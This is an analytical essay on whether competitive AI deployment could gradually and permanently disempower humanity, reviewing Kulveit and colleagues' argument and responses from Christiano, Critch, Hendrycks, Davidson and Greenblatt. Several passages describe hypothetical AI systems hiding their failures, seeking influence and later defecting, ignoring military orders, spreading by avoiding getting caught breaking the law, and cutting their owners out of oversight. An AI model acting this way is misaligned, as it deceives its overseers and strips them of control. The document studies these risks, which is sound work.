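# Whether competitive AI development could cause catastrophic displacement of human work and decisions

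## What is claimed, and what would make it a catastrophe

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their own civilisation without anyone seizing it from them. Firms, governments and individuals replace people with artificial intelligence one role at a time, each for a sensible reason such as cost or speed, and the replacements add up until humanity can no longer steer its future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set the idea out at length. It is easiest to examine as a chain of four claims:

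1. Competition rewards replacing people. Once AI does a job as well for less money, whoever uses it gains on whoever does not.
2. Replacement spreads, from paid work into decisions and personal relationships.
3. People lose influence as a result, because much of their influence comes from others needing them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.
4. The loss cannot be undone.

A critic can accept the early claims and reject a later one. An economist might grant that firms will automate most office work and still expect voters to keep control of government. A historian might expect people to lose real influence but later win it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that, for every route to an AI catastrophe, evidence for one step does not carry over to the whole pathway. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the four claims an 80% chance,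 assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so a person can find every step likely and still think the conclusion less likely than not.

Different steps in the chain also need different kinds of evidence. Employment figures from 2026 are direct evidence on whether replacement is spreading, but no employment figure could establish that a loss of influence is permanent.

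All of this depends on AI matching people across most tasks, since workers can otherwise move to the tasks that AI does badly, as they did after earlier waves of automation. In December 2026 the strongest systems write software, do research-level mathematics and work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. People still do most physical work, and forecasters disagree about when AI will match them at the tasks it cannot yet do. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). Survey figures for the United States show that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% the previous November, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours (Nordqvist, *Nearly half of employed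 US adults say they use Generative AI*, 2026). A separate study by Gallup and two partners put weekly users at 28% of employees (summarised in Chalfant, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 2026).

### Losing a role and losing influence

Displacement means AI takes over a person's role in doing a job, making a decision or being part of someone's social life. Disempowerment is a larger loss. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for people who are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

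A furniture maker might employ a purchasing manager to choose its timber suppliers. At first she uses an AI model to compare quotes faster, which economists call augmentation. Later the firm automates her job, and an AI agent displaces her by comparing quotes, negotiating and placing the orders. But the owner still sets the budget, requires timber from certified forests, and can read what the agent bought, switch it off and hire a buyer again. If the manager finds other work at similar pay, she keeps her income, her vote and her savings. She has lost a role she may have liked, but neither she nor the owner has lost much influence.

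Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) help to explain why in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that it always depends on who holds it and at what level. A person can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. The owner no longer decides which sawmill gets Tuesday's order, but still decides what the firm makes and what it will pay for. The manager can fare worse. If no firm wants a human buyer any more, and AI does every other job she could retrain for, she loses her earnings while the owner's profits rise.

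The owner's position can weaken too. Suppose that every supplier also sells through an agent, prices move in seconds, and after ten years nobody at the firm knows a sawmill to telephone. The owner still has the right to take purchasing back, but would lose orders to competitors that kept using agents. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By that test, the furniture maker began with all three and ended with a right that is too damaging to use. The first handover did not make the later stages inevitable, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether they follow.

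Disempowerment also comes in degrees. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative when people stay well off but lose their share of influence, and absolute when they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, is a useful gauge of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States and say it has been stable for over a century, though published figures vary with how statisticians treat the self-employed. If it fell towards zero, most people would depend on their assets or the state for income. They might live comfortably, but they would no longer have a wage to bargain over or work to withhold. In the absolute case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities too expensive even as total output grew.

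Throughout the example, the purchasing agent did what the owner wanted. That makes it aligned in the usual narrow sense, which is that an AI system does what the person or organisation it works for intends. Kulveit and colleagues use the word more broadly, for how well any system, including an economy or a government, satisfies what people want. They argue that even if every AI system were aligned in the narrow sense, the economy as a whole could drift away from what people want.

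### Who is competing

Developers, the companies that build AI models, compete for users, investment and technical lead. A developer with a weaker model loses customers, so it has a reason to release more capable and more independent systems quickly. This competition affects how good and how cheap AI becomes. By itself, it displaces few people outside these companies, because AI takes over people's roles only when it is put to use.

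Deployers (the firms, public bodies and individuals that use AI) are the ones who replace human work and decisions with it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind rivals that hand substantial control to AI. This competitive pressure is why the furniture maker has trouble taking purchasing back. The pressure could arise even if the world had only one AI developer, if that developer sold to all the furniture makers.

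States also compete, for security and economic power. A country that relied on people for its defence or economic planning might become weaker than one that gave more of this work to AI. The stakes are higher than for firms, because a country that falls behind could lose a war. Restraint is also harder to arrange among states. A government can bind every firm in its territory with one law, so no firm loses ground to a domestic rival by obeying. No authority can do the same for governments, so they have to reach agreements and check each other's compliance. A government that fears falling behind other countries also has a reason to regulate its own AI developers lightly.

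The claim that competition forces the replacement of humans is much stronger for firms and armies than for personal relationships, because people don't fall behind competitors by keeping human friends. If AI companions displace friends and partners, it will mainly be because people like the companions, which developers compete to make likeable. Evidence about firms and armies should therefore not be treated as evidence about private life, or vice versa.

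### Takeover, misuse and slow loss

Most discussion of catastrophic AI risk has been about two other dangers. In a sudden takeover, AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend act abruptly against people, perhaps after deceiving them, and gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. In deliberate misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, and the AI may work exactly as that person intends. Gradual disempowerment does not require AI that schemes against people or a user who intends harm, and there may be no particular day on which it happens.

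The difference affects which precautions would help. Developers can test a model for deception and refuse to help anyone design a pathogen, but neither precaution applies to the furniture maker, whose agent was honest and whose purposes were legal. Chin and colleagues observe that writers on "loss of control" usually mean a failure to constrain the AI itself. They argue that people can also lose control of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without any AI gaining control of those things. Similarly, each firm might control its own agents while nobody had any say over the agents' combined effect on the economy.

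Another possible outcome is power concentration, in which a small group of people gains lasting control over everyone else. Most people would lose influence then too, but some people would still be in control, so this is a competing prediction about where AI leads rather than a milder version of displacement.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat competitive deployment, harmful use and misaligned AI as separate mechanisms that may interact. For example, a society that had already handed its power grid and police to AI would be less able to resist a later takeover by misaligned AI or a would-be dictator.

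### When the loss would be an existential catastrophe

In *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That destruction could be extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". He deliberately excludes even new dark ages if humanity could come out of them. By this standard, neither mass unemployment nor a century of weakened democracy that ends in recovery is an existential catastrophe. The case that displacement by AI would be one therefore depends on the claim that the loss could not be undone.

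If absolute disempowerment went far enough, people could die out, which almost everyone would call a catastrophe. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify. People might live long, comfortable lives for thousands of years in a world that AI runs and that they cannot redirect. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as an existential outcome because they define permanent disempowerment by humanity's loss of influence over its long-term course, even if people survive and prosper materially. Kulveit and colleagues agree that it would be an enormous loss of potential, since people could no longer direct resources to ends they had chosen.

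A definition in terms of value can give a different answer. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several definitions, one of which counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. Under this definition, whether the comfortable, AI-run world is an existential catastrophe depends on how good it is. The loss of human control would be one if that world kept only a twentieth of the value the future could have held, but not if it kept nine-tenths. Greaves adds that the replacement of humanity by another kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are intelligent and sentient. Someone could therefore accept all four claims in the chain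 and still deny, on ethical rather than empirical grounds, that the result would be a catastrophe.

Defining catastrophe as a permanent loss is difficult to apply because nobody can observe permanence at the time. Greaves gives the example of a worldwide totalitarian takeover that looks certain to last. An observer soon afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but would be wrong if the regime fell twenty years later. One remedy is to define catastrophe by expected value, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a loss of human influence has a two in three chance of being permanent, and would destroy 90% of the future's value if permanent and almost none if reversed. The expected loss is then about 60%. This arguably already counts as a catastrophe under the expected-value definition, even though people might still recover, whereas nobody could yet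 say whether it meets a definition that requires permanence.

The choice matters in practice when the process is slow. After a takeover, observers have a date from which to start asking whether the damage will last. Gradual disempowerment might consist only of a long series of handovers, each reversible when it was made. Anyone who waited for proof that the whole series was irreversible would get it only when it was too late to act.

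## The case that competition would push people out for good

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published their argument in January 2025. They presented a conference version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. It is a position paper, meant to defend a view, and it relies on reasoning about incentives rather than on experiments. The argument has six claims, starting with how institutions work today and ending with people unable to feed themselves.

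### Why institutions serve people now

Markets and governments mostly produce what people want. Shops stock food that people like, and most governments keep the water clean. Kulveit and colleagues call such systems "fairly aligned" with human preferences, but stress that this alignment isn't automatic. Governments have turned to seizing property, revoking rights and organising genocides, sometimes within only a few years.

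Kulveit and colleagues' second claim, on which most of their later argument depends, is that institutions serve people, when they do, because people steer them both explicitly and implicitly. Explicit steering is deliberate, as when people vote a government out, boycott a brand or buy the cheaper loaf. Implicit steering comes from being needed. Institutions run on human labour and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. A ruler who cares nothing for children still has a reason to pay for schools if the treasury depends on taxing skilled workers. A mine owner who is indifferent to the local town still needs it to be a place where miners will live. Kulveit and colleagues say this implicit steering is "hard to recognize because we have never seen its absence".

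People's explicit influence depends partly on their being needed. A strike works only because the employer needs the strikers. Shoppers influence what firms make by spending money, and most of them earn that money by working. Even the vote depends partly on people being needed, because a government that cancelled an election would have to worry that its police and civil servants might not turn up for work. If AI made people unnecessary, their explicit influence could therefore weaken even if no laws were repealed.

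Retired people are a difficult case for this view. They do no paid work, yet they vote in large numbers in many democracies, and governments are wary of cutting their pensions. Their influence seems to come from votes, savings and law. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers, who expect to grow old and would oppose a government that abandoned their parents. The evidence fits both explanations, since no country has ever had an electorate in which almost nobody worked.

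The need for people also limits how bad things can get and for how long. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst systems in history relied on human beings, which left those people some influence and eventually brought the systems down if they failed to meet basic needs. A government that starves its farmers runs short of food and soldiers, but one whose farms and army run on AI would not, so it might last indefinitely. Much of the case that the loss would be permanent rests on this difference.

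### What would make people replaceable

On this argument, if institutions rely less on human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results can drift away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues name four things that would drive this change in the economy.

One is the kind of competitive pressure that made it hard for the furniture maker to take purchasing back. It applies to senior managers' decisions as well as to routine work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people would probably compete against teams of humans and AI before competing against AI alone. For example, a bookkeeper would lose clients to another bookkeeper who uses AI before losing them to software alone.

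AI is also cheap to copy. A hospital system that wants a hundred more radiologists has to wait a decade or so for people to train. Once AI can do a radiologist's job, a hundred more copies require only more computing hardware. In an ordinary labour shortage, wages rise until new workers arrive, but here the copies would arrive first and hold wages down.

Gaps in regulation give firms a further reason to automate. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules for their staff and usually pay payroll taxes on them. Few equivalent rules apply to an AI system that does the same work, so a firm can save money by automating even when the AI is no more productive than the person.

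The last driver is falling investment in human skills. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them will spend years learning to translate, and agencies with the same expectation will stop training juniors. The resulting shortage makes AI look like the only option. This decline in training can begin before AI is good enough to do the job, and it slows any later return to human work because fewer skilled people remain.

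A monopolist would be as tempted as a firm with rivals to replace workers with AI that is cheap to copy and lightly taxed. Competition matters more to whether a firm can refuse to do so. A monopolist that liked employing people could afford to continue, while a firm with thin margins and automated rivals might not be able to.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect that where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI will follow those incentives much further than human workers do. An online casino, for example, can earn a large share of its revenue from customers who gamble more than they can afford. Its employees pursue that revenue imperfectly, since some of them feel ashamed, resign or talk to journalists. AI that tailored offers to each customer could pursue it much further while doing exactly what the owners asked.

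AI would come to produce much of what people read, watch and hear, and would provide some of their company. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves, with ideas and habits spreading or dying out. Until now every idea has needed human carriers, so ideas that ruined their carriers tended to fade. The Shakers, an American religious movement whose members were celibate, dwindled from several thousand people to a handful. Once AI can create culture and pass it on, ideas could spread without keeping anyone alive or productive. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, picks this out as one of the paper's great points. It is also one of the hardest to test, because people would still choose much of what they read and watch, and nobody knows how much those choices would limit the spread of such ideas.

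States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, so rulers have a reason to bargain with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented, a worry already raised about states that live on oil revenue. AI could also replace the officials and soldiers who sometimes stop a government by refusing its orders. An attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Elections might continue in an automated state, but its leaders would lose less by disappointing voters, and AI would give them new ways to shape what voters believed.

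### How a loss in one system weakens the others

The fifth claim is that economies, cultures and states depend on each other, so the institution that ought to correct another may be under the same pressure. That could make it harder for people who notice the problem to respond as voters once did, when they used the state to take children out of factories.

Suppose a parliament considers taxing firms that replace their staff with AI, to pay for jobs that only people may do. Ten years earlier the bill would have passed, but automated firms now supply a third of the state's revenue and threaten to move abroad. They fund a campaign against the tax, using AI to write and target its messages, and many voters get their news from assistants that these firms sell. The trade unions that would once have led the campaign for the tax have lost most of their members. The bill fails and the firms grow.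 When someone proposes the tax again five years later, the firms have more money to fight it and the government has fewer other sources of revenue.

Displacement can also start in government or in private life. A government that relies less on its citizens has less reason to protect their wages, and people used to taking an AI's advice at home may have little objection to an AI official.

### Comfortable or destitute

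Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people are likely to end up disempowered if institutions drift together away from human interests. They distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment, and two imagined histories of the same rich country make the difference easier to follow.

In the milder scenario, AI takes over most paid work within thirty years, and the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. Parliament taxes the automated firms and pays every citizen a generous income, so living standards rise and nobody is poor. Ministers use AI to draft budgets and laws. At first they check every line, but later they check only a sample, because countries that check everything grow more slowly. Elections continue as before, and a large majority votes to stop the building of data centres along a stretch of coast. Ministers find that the power grid, the defence system and the income payments all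 depend on the project, and that no official can design an alternative without the AI that recommended it. The payments continue and the data centres are built despite the vote, though each minister acted sensibly.

Absolute disempowerment could begin in the same way, but the payments would stop keeping up with prices. Automated firms would outbid people living on an allowance for electricity, fresh water, and farmland to use for solar panels, making food and rent more expensive. Citizens would protest, but the state would not need their taxes or labour, and its police would be machines, so ministers would have little to lose by letting the allowance shrink. People would sell their land and shares to buy food, leaving them with less income the following year. Because human flourishing takes a substantial amount of the world's resources, Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of process could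 plausibly end in extinction.

In the milder scenario, people are comfortable only because they receive an allowance, which they can no longer defend. So anyone who considers relative disempowerment acceptable in itself still has to explain what would stop it from becoming absolute.

### Earlier versions, and whether the AI has to be misaligned

Writers had made much of this argument before 2025, but they gave a larger role to AI that does not do what people want.

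In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2019) argues that trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, but much less well for the goals behind them, such as preventing crime. Machine learning would widen this gap because it is trial and error on an enormous scale. A police force that relied on it would bring complaints down, eventually by suppressing them and hiding its own failures. For a while people would notice and choose better measures, but later the system would become too complicated for them to correct without AI, which would also be optimising some easily measured goal. This account supplies a mechanism for the claim that AI would follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. Christiano also argues that a state that slowed down would quickly fall behind its competitors economically and militarily.

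The second half of *What failure looks like* describes a faster ending. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that sought influence for its own sake could score very well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Many such systems might behave well for years and then stop during a war or a natural disaster, when people could no longer recover from so many failures at once. People could also lose control without visible destruction, if military leaders one day found that their automated forces ignored an order. Christiano attributes both the slower and the faster outcome to a failure to solve intent alignment, meaning alignment in the narrow sense.

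The AI researcher Andrew Critch shifted attention to the competition between systems in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In its main story, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't fall behind. Automated firms in construction, utilities and other industries trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else, forming what Critch calls a production web. Their workers leave with generous retirement packages. The public gets cheap goods, so it is hard to bring an antitrust case against the firms under a policy that tests for harm to consumers. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking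 water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

Critch then retells the story with the details changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up with the companies instead of losing their business, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or decline. People die out every time. Critch explains this by describing competitive pressure as a robust process, one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead along the way and someone who wanders off will usually rejoin the others. If competition works like this, repairing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take its place, so somebody would have to reduce the pressure itself. This argument is Critch's main contribution,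 but the evidence for it is weak. Critch chose the endings, so the three stories illustrate a robust process but don't show that real economies contain one.

Misalignment still plays a part in the production web. Training for productive business practices gives the companies opaque true objectives, which turn out to conflict with human survival. Critch thinks that giving AI systems better preferences and making their environment less competitive are both valuable, and arguably both necessary. Competition could also pull a company away from its owners' wishes even when its AI is obedient. A board might tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting its members because the meetings slow the company down. The executive complies, and from then on makes choices that the board would not have made.

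Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a reason to expect AI itself to behave worse over time. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents could meet all three. Companies adapt agents to different tasks and restrict them to different degrees, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers adopt the ones that perform best. Hendrycks compares an agent with the rule "don't break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent spreads because it has more options and so performs better whenever cheating helps.

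Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. In simplified form:

change in average trait = (covariance of trait and number of copies ÷ average number of copies) + average change during copying

Suppose that half of all agents are the looser kind, that each of them leaves 1.2 copies for every one a strict agent leaves, and that copying is exact. The looser kind's share rises from 50% to about 55% after one round of copying, 86% after ten and 97% after twenty. A modest advantage is enough for one kind to take over almost the whole population if it persists. But if fines or wary customers gave strict agents the same advantage, they would reach 97% instead. Which kind wins depends on what buyers, regulators and courts reward, which the equation doesn't determine, and Hendrycks argues that point in words and with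 examples from nature and business. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), asking why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without building the kind of model that biologists and economists use all the time.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich also find the argument unconvincing as it stands, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In dog breeding, for example, dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs leave more offspring, yet the result is often a docile animal because people decide which dogs breed. Hendrycks expects people to lose that kind of control over AI. Overseers would begin with careful checks and drop them after months or years without a mistake, and in time AI systems would design their own successors. The disagreement is largely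 about whether customers and regulators would keep selecting for restraint when it costs them money.

Hendrycks's argument, unlike Christiano's, does not require developers in general to fail at alignment. Some might build safe AI and then lose out to others whose AI is less scrupulous. In lecture slides, Hendrycks makes a stronger claim: "Some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection." But he uses "selfish" broadly, for any behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever its intent. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers, perhaps without believing it has done anything wrong. Even the furniture maker's honest purchasing agent could count as selfish in this sense, so firms' adoption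 of such agents would be very weak evidence that deceptive ones will spread.

Kulveit and colleagues go further than all three by arguing that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. They also use implicit alignment to explain why institutions that have long served people might stop doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, accepts their conclusion in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. The claim that alignment is not enough makes the argument more worrying but also harder to defend. It is easy to see why owners would fail to stop an AI that deceives them, but if AI is honest and obedient, proponents have to explain why owners and voters who can see trouble coming don't tell it to change course. Critics reply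 that owners and voters would do so.

### Where the argument is weakest

The account of why firms would replace people is the best-supported part, since it describes ordinary incentives whose effects should eventually show up in employment data. Real examples also support the historical claims. The claim about what happens once institutions no longer need people is harder to support. If nobody has seen institutions operate without implicit alignment, there are no observed cases of its absence leading them to abandon people. States that live on oil revenue are the nearest case, but even they need people to run them.

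The argument about feedback between economy, culture and state has a similar gap. Kulveit and colleagues argue plausibly that when people lose influence in one, they can lose it in another, but they don't estimate how large this effect is, and the outcome depends on its size. Suppose each point of influence people lose causes them to lose another half point elsewhere. An initial loss of one point then leads to further losses of a half, a quarter and so on, and the total never exceeds two points. The losses grow without limit only if each point lost leads to at least one more.

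Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' paper includes only feedback that makes the danger worse, and so depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "Not necessarily." But they give reasons why resistance could fail without showing that it usually would. Jedlička is right that strikes, protests and political movements belong in the account, though including them would not by itself make the predicted outcome better, since a backlash could come too late or could frighten a government into automating its police sooner.

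Kulveit and colleagues also assert that those who resist the pressure to replace people will lose their place to those who don't. Whether that happens depends on how much they give up by resisting. Giving up 1% of its output to keep people in charge would barely affect a country, but giving up half might make it lose its next war.

The claim that the loss would be permanent has the least support, and Kulveit and colleagues vary in how firmly they state it. In the abstract of the conference version, they write that the process "could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence". In the summary on their website, they write that disempowerment "would be global and permanent". Their main reason is that institutions would no longer collapse when they failed people, but this rules out only one means of recovery. People might also regain influence through AI systems that still followed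 instructions, or through a country that had automated less. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Kulveit and colleagues argue at length that people would lose influence, but say much less about why every means of recovery would disappear.

No one knows how to tell how far the process has gone, either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the research that Kulveit and colleagues want: ways to tell helpful AI assistance from harmful displacement, to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is in critical danger, and to measure which remedies work. It adds that researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a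 follow-up by a researcher whom four of Kulveit's group mentored, leaves open how many AI agents a society could contain, and how much their alignment could vary, before stable human influence gave way to a runaway loss.

Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals for slowing or averting the process, but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". That is alarming if the rest of their argument is right, but it is not a reason to think the argument is right. Nobody in 1800 had a concrete plan for dealing with child labour in factories or with industrial smoke, and governments later reduced both, slowly and incompletely.

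## The case that aligned AI would leave some people in charge

Many critics of Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could strip ordinary people of influence, but doubt that it could do this to everyone, including its owners, if it does what they intend. Tom Davidson makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper. He argues that in some of the convincing versions of the story, people lose control because the AI is misaligned and works towards something else. In the rest, the AI obeys a few people, and they end up with the power. He thinks a story in which the AI is aligned and every human still loses power can be coherent, but he has not found one that is about as plausible as an AI takeover or a coup carried out with AI. He guesses, without a calculation, that such stories are ten times less likely than extreme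 power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger had raised similar objections in comments on the forum LessWrong when the paper came out. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, acknowledged that Greenblatt had made "an obvious objection that we didn't directly address in the paper".

Imagine a country of ten million people where AI does all the work. If forty shareholders and ministers can still decide together whether to build a dam, power is concentrated, but if even they can't decide it, everyone is disempowered. A laid-off bus driver might not notice the difference. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* defines its subject as humanity losing the ability to exert any meaningful influence over civilisation, and a world with forty rulers arguably falls outside that definition.

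Power can also become concentrated without a coup. Davidson finds the paper's mechanisms much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a few owners stay in control, simply because those owners let markets take their course. Rose Hadshar, interviewed by Zershaaneh Qureshi, expects gradual concentration and deliberate power grabs to reinforce each other. A power grab becomes easier when people have less economic power to resist it and are slower to notice it because they are confused about events.

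Critics who argue that aligned AI would leave some people in charge don't mean this as good news. In the comments on Mowshowitz's essay about the paper, one reader argued that humanity's potential would technically survive if a billionaire killed almost everyone and ruled through obedient AI. Another called this disgusting. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe supports the second reader because it includes a permanent dystopia. The critics are therefore disputing who would end up in control, not how much is at stake.

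### Who would receive the profits

Kulveit and colleagues start from people losing their wages. Davidson replies that the income still has to go to someone. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies should push those wages down to the cost of running them, because more hardware can be built quickly. If wages stay high anyway, a government could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Competition also doesn't obviously force owners to give up their property. A furniture maker who lets AI run the whole business can compete as hard as a firm that belongs to an AI, and still collect the profit. Roger adds that shareholders could spend this surplus on whatever they liked, however eccentric, as rich shareholders do now.

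*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* answers with the history of Europe's landed aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, when factories and railways needed huge investment. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players. Capital changed form, and most of the growth went to new firms that the old owners didn't own. Suppose a landowning class has 90% of a country's capital, and its estates grow at 3% a year while new industries grow at 10%. After fifty years the class is more than four times as rich, but its share has fallen to 25%.

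An investor could avoid this by owning a share of everything. That is hard even now, because index funds hold established companies and most start-ups are closed to outside investors. In the 2025 discussion of Davidson's notes, a defender of the paper pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Owners also lose out when they can't tell what an investment is worth. For example, a landlord who lends £1,000 at 10% to the inventor of a loom gets £100 in interest, even if the loom earns £5,000.

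But the inventor was also a person, so the example shows one group of people losing ground to another. Readers disagreed about how much the nobles lost, since the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average but many noble families have dropped out of the class. Aligned AI would also change the example. One reader of the essay compared it to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had that share of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to enriching them. The inventor would then have handed over the £5,000. Laws that keep people out of the best investments also exclude AI systems at least as firmly, so Davidson concluded that these laws favour the well-placed humans who are allowed in.

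For people as a whole to lose their share, AI systems would have to keep what they earn or control what people nominally own. Roger expects no powerful society to grant AI strong property rights until it is confident that the AI is aligned. One of Kulveit's co-authors agreed about the legal rights but expected that, in practice, competition would push firms to let AI make financial decisions, which people would then struggle to check. Kulveit compares this to the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors have since about the thirteenth century, though the king no longer has much say in what it collects or how the government spends it.

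A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs had the example of Louis XVI's execution to consider. Another problem with the comparison is that power passed from kings to ministers and members of parliament who had ambitions of their own, which an obedient AI would lack. The comparison works better if the AI obeys an institution rather than the person at the top of it, as Kulveit expects.

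### Copying the winning strategy

Greenblatt thinks people with aligned AI could keep their position even without cooperating, based on an idea from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that a group of people could copy any strategy that an unaligned AI with similar resources could use to gain influence over the long-run future, and gain about as much. Suppose people with aligned AI hold 99% of the world's wealth and unaligned systems hold 1%. If the best route to influence is building chip factories, the people can build 99 for every one that the unaligned systems build. Both sides then grow at the same rate, and the split stays at 99 to 1. The people can do this without knowing anything about chips, because they only need to ask their AI, in Christiano's words, to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want".

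Christiano assumed this for the sake of argument and described ways it could fail. People want to enjoy their money as well as invest it. If they devote only a tenth of their resources to the long-run future, while unaligned systems with 1% of all resources devote everything, those systems end up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano considers that a one-time loss. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's value. Dai also argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one with no user to respect, and that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano also worried that people might simply give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea.

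The argument does not extend to people who start with no capital. Copying preserves existing shares, so a family that lives on wages and owns nothing would still own nothing when the wages stopped. At best, the argument shows that owners as a group stay in control, which implies that power will be concentrated unless somebody spreads ownership first.

A defender of the paper answered Greenblatt with a thought experiment. Teams A and B each consist of people and AI, and the people start in charge. The people on A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people on B give the same order, but add that they must stay in charge. If only the stronger team survives, it will probably be A, whose people will have given up control by then.

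Greenblatt responded that if alignment is solved, the extra condition barely handicaps B. B's AI can compete just as hard, let the people decide how to use what it wins, and use a small fraction of it to keep them alive. He also considered a case in which alignment isn't solved. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and it pauses for a month to make its AI trustworthy, which works half the time. B now finishes first only if it began more than a month ahead, a chance of 2 in 6. Since the pause works only half the time, B's chance of finishing first with a trustworthy AI is 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 2 if it had not needed to pause. The pause greatly reduces B's chances, but B has to make it only once.

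A cost that recurred every year would be much worse than a one-time cost. Suppose A and B start with equal wealth. If B gives up a tenth of its wealth immediately and then grows as fast as A, its share of the total stays at 47%. If B instead gives up nothing at first but grows at 9% a year while A grows at 10%, its share falls to 29% after a century and 1% after five centuries. Greenblatt, who expects a one-time cost, thought his opponent expected a recurring one, and saw this as a crux of their disagreement.

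Duvenaud imagines the permanent kind by comparing people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. These representatives can't always create wealth as well as humans who have no monkeys to look after, so they become a small and weak constituency. Businesses bid for the forest and the government taxes it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they run out of money paying rent.

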